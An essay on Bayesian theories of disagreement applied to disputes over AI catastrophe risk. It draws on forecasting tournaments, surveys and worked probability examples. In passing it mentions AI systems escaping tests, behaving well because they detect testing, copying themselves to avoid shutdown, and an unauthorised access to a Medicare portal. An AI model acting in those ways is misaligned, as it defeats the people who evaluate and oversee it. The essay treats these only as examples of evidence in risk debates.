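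Before the report, both had a credence of 10%. Now they are 35 points apart, and both have handled the report correctly by their own standards. The remaining-difference view implies that they already disagreed when their credences were the same. That isn't absurd, because they would have given different answers if asked what a worrying report would mean. But it means that two people can disagree in this sense while being equally confident in the claim itself.

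Bullock examined formal models of Bayesian learning and concluded that, contrary to what people often assume, learning more need not make Bayesians agree more, and disagreement between political partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He doesn't claim that most partisans are Bayesians, only that their reactions to new information are surprisingly consistent with that ideal. So if a report of an AI system breaking out of a test worries one reader and reassures another, who thinks it shows that testing works, we can't infer from this alone that either is biased.

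Ana and Dora may still have more to share. Dora can tell Ana what companies do after a bad report. If Ana believes her and had no other evidence on the point, Ana should come down to 5% too. That would remove the difference the first document created, so how much they differ depends on when they stop sharing.

It isn't obvious when they should stop. Perhaps Dora can't name a company and just has a feeling, after years in the job, that reports like this are a good sign. That feeling could be a different prior or evidence that she can't put into an email. Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ, and suggests careers, friends and kindergarten teachers. Whatever cause we name, we can go back to the time before it and treat it as information that arrived later. Cowen and Hanson follow this reasoning back to conception, and point out that human DNA has far too few bits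 to encode detailed opinions on everything people can disagree about, so most of what we believe must come from our surroundings.

The view that people disagree only if they still differ after sharing everything needs a limit on what "everything" includes. If it includes every experience that ever shaped a person, there may be very little disagreement in the world, but if people share only what they can write down, much of the remaining difference may still be an information gap. One possible limit is two days of discussion with all the documents available. Researchers who have brought skeptics and worried forecasters together to discuss AI risk have had to set such a limit in practice.

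### Is an argument information?

Go back to Ben before he has seen any report or logs. He is at 10% for the whole test. Ana asks how likely the system is to go outside its scope on a single run, and he says 2%. She reminds him that the test consists of twenty runs, which he knew, and he agrees that they are independent. She then points out that the chance of at least one incident is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

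Ben checks the arithmetic and moves to 33%, though Ana hasn't told him anything about the system. An ideal reasoner would have done the calculation without her, so by the usual Bayesian standard she gave him no evidence, and his 10% was a mistake. This seems like a real disagreement that an argument resolved. If so, someone who holds the remaining-difference view would do better to ask what difference is left after people share their evidence but before they share their arguments.

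The line between information and argument isn't sharp. Cowen and Hanson mention a technical device, "impossible possible states", that lets a Bayesian be unsure about logic and arithmetic. Using it, we can say that before Ben did the sum, he had not ruled out states in which twenty chances of 2% make 10%. Ana's argument then eliminates those states much as a report eliminates others, so on this model her argument counts as information.

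Unlike arithmetic, many arguments about AI risk raise possibilities the listener hadn't considered. For example, someone may point out that an AI system could behave well during a test because it can tell that it is being tested. A listener who, like Eli, was unaware of this possibility has observed nothing new, but now has to decide how much probability to give it and which other possibilities to take that probability from. Two people can easily do this differently, and it isn't clear that either has made a mistake.

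Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers "Bayesian wannabes", people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. He shows that if two of them agree that their estimates satisfy certain simple consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about something only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

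Average error has the same value in every state of the world, so no observation of the AI system bears on it. It is like a digit of pi that nobody has calculated yet. If Ana and Ben are wannabes of this kind and knowingly stay at 40% and 10%, they must also disagree about something they could settle with more calculation but not with more reports. Hanson concludes that such disagreements aren't fundamentally about differing information.

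That result goes against the idea that people argue about AI mainly because some of them have read more than others. But it applies only to people who share a prior and know that they differ, so it doesn't cover Ben before he hears from Ana, or survey respondents who have never compared answers.

If the difference comes from how people think rather than what they have seen, averaging becomes reasonable again. Cowen and Hanson note that anyone's estimate depends partly on their "mental context", such as their style of analysis, their assumptions and what they have been thinking about lately. People who want the truth but don't know which context is most reliable should prefer an average of estimates from many contexts to their own estimate. So John should listen to Mary even if they saw the same things.

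### Whether people can honestly go on disagreeing

Cowen and Hanson suspect that people keep disagreeing after they have talked because most start out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. If John and Mary each have a prior like this, small random influences on their first opinions on a topic are enough to keep them disagreeing indefinitely.

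Cowen and Hanson think people would not accept such priors in others, though they leave open whether the priors are rational. We complain about the school administrator who picks his own son for an award, and about the judge who hears a case in which he has an interest. We usually accept that these people believe what they say, but object that they don't have good enough reason to believe it. Cowen and Hanson conclude that much of our own disagreement is dishonest by the standards we apply to others. By "dishonest" they mean that people break rules they want everyone else to follow, usually while deceiving themselves about it, not that they are lying.

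Cowen and Hanson also describe an argument against keeping a prior just because it is yours. If you learned that a memory error had changed a belief you had held for years, you would want to change it back. But your earliest beliefs may also have come from a process that had nothing to do with the truth. If you think you could just as easily have got the other person's prior, it is unclear why you should favour your own. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students, calls their paper one of the most "worldview-destabilizing" he has ever read.

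Wei Dai, who has argued about this with Hanson online, is willing to grant that differences in priors and computation are irrational. He still thinks people can honestly and reasonably disagree, because evolution probably gave us random differences of both kinds and nobody seems to know how to remove them, even in principle. He therefore thinks two people who disagree should try to find exactly where their priors or calculations differ, rather than aim for immediate agreement. Hanson answered that you can always move your opinion towards the other person's, and that if refusing to makes you less accurate on average, he feels entitled to call the refusal irrational. Dai asked how far one should move, and what the average was taken over.

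If Ana and Ben both start at 10%, and independent evidence brings her to 40% and him to 25%, Ana should move away from Ben's estimate when she hears it, up to 67%, because his evidence also raised his estimate. Moving closer makes more sense when the difference is in computation, which is the case Hanson was discussing. But people who know only that they differ often can't tell whether the difference is in information or computation, so "move closer" isn't safe advice in general.

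Dai has made a related complaint about Hanson's proposal that your prior should fit your beliefs about how you came to have it. Dai objects that the test gives a robot whose prior fails it no guidance on how to repair itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay about the proposal, accepts this objection but agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with such a robot. A person who discovers that their prior about AI came from the science fiction they read as a child would be in much the same position.

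Aaronson goes further and gives up using common priors to understand disagreement. He says five-year-olds at Sunday school are, to some extent, getting their priors there rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He doesn't think this makes every prior rational. But you can work out what you would believe with someone else's prior without coming to believe it. Ana can work out what her estimate would be with Cara's prior and still be at 40%.

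If Dai and Aaronson are right, Ana and Cara may be left with a difference that neither can remove and that doesn't reflect badly on either. The argument from self-favouring priors still has some force, because Ana should ask whether she has any reason to trust her starting point other than that it is hers. She may well have none, but Cara may not have one either, and then neither would know what starting point to adopt instead.

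### Deference and understanding

Suppose Ben could go from 10% to 40% either by reading the report or by taking Ana's word for it. A survey would record the same number in both cases, but his reasons for the estimate would differ.

If Ben has read the report and the evaluators withdraw it, he goes back to 10%. If he has instead deferred to Ana, he may not realize that the withdrawal affects his estimate. If he later reads the report himself, he may take it for new evidence and multiply his odds by six again, which would put him at 80%. If Cara hears that both Ana and Ben are at 40%, she may count their estimates as independent evidence, though both rest on the same report.

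Deference can also hide a disagreement that would remain after both people had read the same report. If Ben knows the evaluators and thinks their reports are weak evidence, reading this one might move his estimate only to 18%. But if he defers to Ana without asking what she has read, he adopts her estimate of 40%, and neither finds out that they would have disagreed about how strong the report is as evidence.

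In his talk, Aaronson describes two conflicting standards of rationality. One is that we should judge ideas on their merits, whoever holds them. The other, which is Bayesian, is that a sensible person's opinion is itself evidence for what they believe. For people who meet Aumann's conditions, learning that a rational friend disagrees should be as troubling as finding a contradiction in their own thinking, even if they don't know the friend's reasons. Aaronson thinks the tension between these standards is behind many of the most intractable debates of the modern world. In arguments about whether the public should trust AI experts, one side often points to what the experts believe while the other asks to see the reasons.

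Both ways of getting to 40% require trust, but Ben has to trust Ana about different things:

| What Ben has to trust | To adopt Ana's 40% | To use her report |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is saying what she really thinks | yes | no |
| Ana started from the same prior as Ben | yes | no |
| Ana judged the strength of the report well | yes | no |
| the evaluators did their work properly | yes, through Ana | yes |
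| Ana would also have sent him a reassuring report | no | yes |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose that three evaluators examined the system independently, and that Ana sends Ben a worrying report if any of them wrote one. Each evaluator writes such a report about 60% of the systems that will go outside their scope and 10% of those that won't. The chance that at least one of the three writes one is about 94% if the system will go outside its scope and 27% if it won't, a ratio of about 3.5. Ben should therefore raise his estimate of the chance that the system will go outside its scope to only 28%, even though the report is genuine and he has read it carefully. If he doesn't know how Ana chose the report, he will raise his estimate to 40%.

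To avoid this, he has to ask her what else she has seen. People who argue about AI risk have reason to ask the same question, because they mostly get their documents from someone who wants them to be more worried or less worried.

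## How much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from missing information

When a skeptic and a worried researcher give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe, they may be like Ana and Ben, who agree once both have read the report, or like Ana and Cara, who still disagree after reading it. Researchers have looked for evidence on this in a forecasting tournament, surveys, a public lecture and podcast interviews. Their findings count against the simplest explanation, that skeptics would worry if they heard the arguments, but we can learn much less from them about information gaps in general.

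### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and *superforecasters*, generalists who had done unusually well at predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and later in mixed teams, with incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two medians differ by 3.0 bits in log-odds, a little more than the strength of Ana's report.

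The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that this was because many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their outlook. Both explanations involve missing information, and the institute designed its next study partly to test them.

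### Eight weeks of discussion

The next study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposed views work together to find out why they differ. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts unusually well. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute found them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and the wider effective altruism movement. It expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that would last at least a million years.

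Each participant put in 25 to 100 hours, with a median of 80 among the skeptics and 31 in the concerned group. The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarize each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds.

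| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but the skeptics' mean fell, so the direction in which the skeptics moved depends on which average is used. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, and by about a twelfth in log-odds, from 8.4 bits to 7.7.

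Three independent reports as strong as Ana's would add up to slightly more than 7.7 bits and take a skeptic from 0.12% to about 21%. So a few good pieces of evidence that only one side had would be enough to explain a difference of this size. But after eight weeks, the concerned group hadn't shown the skeptics any evidence that the skeptics found nearly that strong.

Even this small change in the estimates may have had little to do with the discussion. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another member had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of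 one, and the last gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

To check whether the groups understood each other, the institute asked everyone at the end to give the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' own arguments included that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. When the concerned group listed the skeptics' best arguments, they gave much the same ones. The skeptics did about as well at describing the concerned group's arguments, mentioning the speed of progress, the difficulty of the technical problem and the incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement.

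However, a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' list left out an argument made by a member of the concerned group, that survival would require many things to go right. This reverses one of the skeptics' main arguments, so missing it would be significant. A few participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

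The groups agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group expected this in about 2045.

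Part of the disagreement seems to come from different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. Both sides know both facts, so this part of their disagreement is more like the one between Ana and Cara than the one between Ana and Ben.

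According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Small changes of mind are common in projects of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that taking part in an adversarial collaboration had shifted their own beliefs or their opponent's, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

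### How much a single answer could change

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts on four, then scored the questions by two measures.

*Value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. For example, a person might put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%, and think there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will have shown that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average 20%, because if she expected to be more worried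 on average in 2030, she should be more worried now.

Write u for her present estimate, u₁ for her estimate after a yes, u₀ for her estimate after a no, and P(C) for the chance of a yes. The examples that Rosenberg and colleagues give fit this formula:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=P(C)\,D(u_1,u)+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,D(u_0,u)$$

$$D(q,u)=q\log_{10}\frac{q}{u}+(1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-u}$$

D is the size of the step from u to q. It uses logarithms because the institute thinks that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. In the example, the step up to 28% has a size of 0.0080 and the step down to 15.7% has a size of 0.0027. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of 0.0045. An infallible oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so this question has about 2% of the oracle's value. The median participant's single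 best question had 5.3% of the oracle's value in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

These percentages look tiny, but even Ana's report, which accounts for the entire difference between her and Ben, would get only 19% of the oracle's score. Before the report exists, Ben thinks there is a 15% chance that the evaluators will write a worrying one, which would raise his estimate to 40%, and an 85% chance that they won't, which would lower it to 4.7%.

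*Value of discrimination* is how much closer together the answer would bring two people. If a and b are their present estimates, the subscripts 1 and 0 again mark a yes and a no, p is the chance of a yes, and d measures how far apart two estimates are, the idea is

$$\mathrm{VOD}=d(a,b)-\bigl[p\,d(a_1,b_1)+(1-p)\,d(a_0,b_0)\bigr]$$

The institute calculates d from accuracy scores, based on how much each person would gain by switching to the other's view if the other were right. The idea is easier to see in percentage points. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and a worried forecaster puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. If it didn't, the skeptic would drop to 0.1% and the worried forecaster to 0.7%. They are 39 points apart now, but they would agree if the growth happened and be only 0.6 points apart if it didn't. Learning the answer would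 remove almost all of the difference because their disagreement is really about growth, which the skeptic thinks has a 1% chance of happening and the worried forecaster thinks has a 44% chance.

Questions this good are bound to be rare. If two people agree on p, then, because each person's future estimates average out to the present one,

$$a-b=p\,(a_1-b_1)+(1-p)\,(a_0-b_0)$$

If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, they can't expect learning the answer to bring their risk estimates closer in percentage points, because the gap between their estimates now is the average of the gaps they may have later. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. Where people agree about near-term developments, nobody should expect news of those developments to bring their estimates of extinction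 risk closer.

One of the best cruxes for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Skeptics who weren't moved by theory said they would respond to a real demonstration, and members of the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years of progress went by without one. Faster near-term economic growth, which people often bring up in these arguments, was a weak crux for both groups.

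The 5% doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from missing information. An information gap requires one side to have evidence the other lacks, and in 2023 neither side knew what METR would find by 2030. The score also depends on what people expect. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, so skeptics have to expect small changes even if a large one is coming. The institute also didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once.

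### Does the study rule out missing information?

Some journalists concluded that access to information doesn't explain the gap. This is partly right for the eleven skeptics in the study. They had spent a median of 80 hours on the question and could state the case for worrying about AI in terms that worried people would accept, so another essay probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

The conclusion doesn't carry over to people in general, because of how the institute chose its participants. The skeptics had already been through months of the tournament, where they could argue with experts, and had still given a figure below 1%. Anyone the tournament had made much more worried wasn't eligible. Suppose Ana emails her report to a hundred people, invites only those who are still at 10% to a meeting, and finds that reading it out again changes nothing. She has learned that the people at the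 meeting are like Cara, but not how many of the hundred were like Ben before she emailed them.

Differences in whom they trust may also have kept the groups from agreeing. One of the most informative cruxes for skeptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, one was whether highly respected safety researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because when people whose reasoning we trust change their minds, we take it as a sign of new evidence. Yet each group had just spent eight weeks learning what the other thought, and its views hardly changed. One skeptic complained that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos". The question, as with the public difference between Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg, is why neither side treats the other's opinion as stronger evidence.

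A safety researcher's or a superforecaster's experience may also be as hard to pass on as Dora's was, and someone can summarize an argument without having the experience that makes it convincing. The institute acknowledges that a deeper kind of understanding may exist and take longer to reach. The reading list and the expert sessions were aimed at the skeptics, so the study was a better test of what skeptics were missing than of what the concerned group was missing.

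The study had no control group of similar people who made the same forecasts at the same times without any discussion, so we can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news about GPT-4. If the news alone would have brought the concerned group from 25% down to 20%, the discussion had no effect on their forecast. If the news would have driven the groups further apart, the discussion did more to reduce their disagreement than the figures suggest.

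A commenter on the institute's summary thinks the worried side is the one that should learn from the result. He says that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when one fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, this is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He would have thought differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. His point has some force, but the institute picked superforecasters who were already skeptical, so it is less surprising that they stayed skeptical than it would be if they had been picked at random.

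### Experts who know the vocabulary

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, which seems to suggest that some of the disagreement does come from missing information. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about a tenth responded. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preventing themselves from being switched off. 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

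People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another term was *scalable oversight*, which refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field's figures don't show that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the key ideas of AI safety, although *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as showing this. The correlation of −0.23 is weak. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity with instrumental convergence statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers to that question. The causation could also run the other way, if people who already find an AI catastrophe plausible are more likely to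 read about it.

Field's sample gives this explanation some support. About one respondent in eleven worked on AI safety, and most of these came from a single fellowship programme, which also supported the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strongly agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety workers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. This small group, who had chosen to work on the subject, probably contributes a good deal to the correlation. Field also points out that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey.

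He also ran a small experiment, which avoids the problem. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about AI or other technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect, and 24 of the 111 respondents had dropped out by the last part of the survey. If a few pages were all that skeptical experts lacked, concern should have risen more clearly. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and knowing a field involves much more than that.

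The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. Skeptical engineers and worried safety researchers may therefore each lack information the other has.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience before and after it heard the arguments from someone who believes them. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, before taking questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both times. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction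 or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies go on developing it largely unimpeded.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they already knew:

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
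| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is the pattern we would expect if the newcomers had lacked information. The same talk contains more that is new to someone who has heard little before, just as Ana's report does nothing for a person who has already read it. (The drop among experts is two people out of ten, which could easily be chance.)

But the estimates from before the talk don't fit so well. If hearing the arguments for the first time adds 12 points, people who heard them years ago should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and initial estimates. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who keep reading find good counterarguments. Selection could also have hidden a correlation at Harvard, because a newcomer who attends an evening talk about a book with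 that title is probably already worried. It may also explain the correlation in Field's survey.

After the talk, the people who knew least now gave the highest estimates, the opposite of the correlation Field found. Hearing the same hour-long talk had created a difference between people with different backgrounds.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the result. One of the two researchers was the speaker. There was no control group, the second survey came straight after the talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with it, even though their answers were anonymous. The audience rated its earlier familiarity only afterwards, when the talk might have changed how much people thought they had known. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, which compares the observed split, 29 people up and 6 down, with an even chance of going up or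 down. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't chance, but it doesn't show whether the cause was evidence, eloquence or the mood in the room.

### What podcast guests contradict each other about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) studied people who had mostly never argued with each other. The researchers used several large language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI research. For each conclusion a guest reached, the models listed the premises, filled in those the guest had left unsaid, and labelled each as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and picked out the root contradictions, the ones that didn't depend on any other.

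On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments reached conclusions that one person couldn't hold together:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Although the guests talked mostly about facts, most of their disagreements were about causes and the future, and the rest were about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one.

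Counting contradictions can't show that missing facts play only a small part, because people don't deny what they have never heard. Suppose Ana and Ben went on the podcast. Ana would say that evaluators had written a worrying report, so there was a serious chance that the system would go outside its scope. Ben would say that such systems usually behave, and wouldn't mention the report because he had never heard of it. Nothing he said would contradict Ana's claim that the report exists. The count would include only the contradiction between their forecasts, although the whole difference comes from a fact that Ben lacks.

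The finding does count against another explanation, that the two sides of the existential-risk debate want different things. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. Their own method has obvious weaknesses. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had to supply, and two human coders checked the results for a sample of only thirty speakers. The reasons guests give in an interview may also differ from the ones that convinced them.

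### Whether events since 2023 have brought the groups closer

Public progress in AI has given both sides much new evidence since the adversarial collaboration, and some of it reflects badly on the skeptics' forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems had reached the necessary level by 2025, as Kestin and Soares note. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that were later achieved.

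The two groups may still disagree about catastrophe. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance to very powerful AI by 2100. If it comes sooner than they thought, they have to change the date, but they can still believe that killing everyone is hard and that people will respond to the danger in time. The participants also told the institute in 2023 that progress in many AI capabilities wouldn't be a strong crux for them. Going by their own forecasts, better benchmark scores probably haven't closed much of the gap.

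An onlooker may have more reason than the participants to change their estimate. Suppose the onlooker at first thought that the skeptics, at 0.12%, and the concerned group, at 20%, were equally likely to have the better picture of AI, and so put the risk at about 10%. If something surprising then happens that the skeptics had given a 10% chance and the concerned group a 30% chance, the concerned group's picture becomes three times as likely as the skeptics', and the onlooker's estimate rises to 15%. This assumes that people who are right about the next few years are also more reliable about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves that question open, and expects to know much more about the short-term forecasts in 2030, when most of its questions will have answers.

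### Facts that only a laboratory has

The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than arguments would. But the company that runs an AI system will often be the first to find out when something goes wrong with it.

In August 2026, OpenAI learned of access to a Medicare portal that had taken place in June. (Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people.) Until August, even the company lacked this evidence. Some people at OpenAI then had it while outside forecasters did not, however much those forecasters had read, until the company reported the access on September 10 and anyone could take it into account.

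Learning about the incident may well justify only a small change in anyone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. But suppose an OpenAI employee who knew about it had discussed AI risk with an outside skeptic in late August, and they had exchanged every document they were free to share and still given different probabilities. The skeptic would probably have attributed the remaining difference to priors, and would have had no way of finding out that some of it came from a fact the employee couldn't mention.

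## How to measure disagreement when people know different things

A survey of the OpenAI employee and the outside skeptic would have recorded their two probabilities, but not that one probability depended on a confidential fact. To measure how much people disagree, a researcher has to record more than their probabilities, and what else to record depends on how the researcher defines disagreement.

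Ana first thought there was a 10% chance that the AI system would go outside its scope, and she raised that to 40% after reading the evaluation report. Another person, Carl, started at 1% and is still there because he hasn't read the report.

| What counts as disagreement | What to record | Result for Ana and Carl |
|---|---|---|
| any difference in credence | both credences | 40% against 1% |
| a difference that is common knowledge | both credences, and what each person thinks the other's is | none, if Carl has never heard of Ana's estimate |
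| conflicting beliefs | whether each person holds a view, and on which event | depends on whether Ana, at 40%, is suspending judgement |
| the difference that remains after sharing | both credences again, once Carl has read the report | 40% against 5.7% |

Common knowledge is the hardest of these to record. A researcher can ask Carl what he thinks Ana's credence is, and what he thinks she would guess about his, but no finite list of such questions can establish it. It is easier to create common knowledge by reading out both estimates while Ana and Carl are on the same call. The researcher can then ask each of them again. If their answers still differ, and each believes the other, they disagree knowingly.

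### Splitting the gap between Ana and Carl

How much of the difference between Ana and Carl comes from the report? Ana's odds are 6:9 and Carl's are 1:99, so hers are 66 times as high as his. Before she read the report, her odds were 1:9, which was already 11 times as high as his. The report multiplied them by 6, and 6 times 11 is 66. In log-odds, the two factors add up:

$$\log_2 66=\log_2 6+\log_2 11$$

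$$6.04=2.58+3.46$$

The gap is 6.04 bits. The report accounts for 2.58 of them, or 43%, and the different priors account for the other 3.46. (With natural logarithms, the gap is 4.19, of which 1.79 is the report and 2.40 the priors. The shares are the same.)

Now Carl reads the report and interprets it as Ana did. His odds go from 1:99 to 6:99, a probability of 5.7%. Sharing the report has narrowed the gap from 39 percentage points to 34.3, a reduction of only 12%. Someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that the missing information hardly mattered.

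But suppose Ana had never read the report either. She would be at 10% and Carl at 1%, a gap of 9 points. By that comparison, the report accounts for 30 of the 39 points, or 77%.

| | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| only Ana has read the report | 39 | 6.04 |
| both have read it | 34.3 | 3.46 |
| neither has read it | 9 | 3.46 |

Measured in percentage points, the report accounts for 12% of the disagreement if we give it to Carl and 77% if we take it away from Ana. Measured in log-odds, it accounts for 43% either way.

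The 43% assumes that Carl would find the report as strong as Ana did. If he gave it a likelihood ratio of only 2, he would move to 2%, and sharing the report would remove 1 of the 6.04 bits. Of the remaining 5.04 bits, 3.46 would come from the priors and 1.58 from their different interpretations of the report.

### Which scale to use

Log-odds suit questions about causes, such as how much of a disagreement comes from one piece of evidence, while percentage points are better for questions about consequences. If an incident during the test would cost the company $10 million, Ana expects a loss of $4 million and Carl, before reading the report, expects a loss of $100,000. After reading it, he expects a loss of about $570,000. They are now much closer in log-odds, but the gap between their expected losses has only shrunk from $3.9 million to about $3.4 million.

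Percentage points are also better than log-odds for predicting whether future evidence will bring people together, because a consistent person's current credence equals the average credence they expect to have later, and the same isn't true of their log-odds. Before the evaluators report, Ben is at 10%. He expects a 15% chance of moving to 40% and an 85% chance of moving to 4.7%, which average out to 10%. But the average of his expected log-odds is 0.6 bits lower than his current log-odds, so a researcher who used log-odds might wrongly think that Ben expects to become less worried.

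The choice of scale can reverse a finding. In the adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people worried about AI, both groups also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than those for an existential catastrophe, where the final medians were 20% and 0.12%. The gap is smaller in log-odds, at 5.5 bits compared with 7.7, but larger in percentage points, at 31 compared with about 20.

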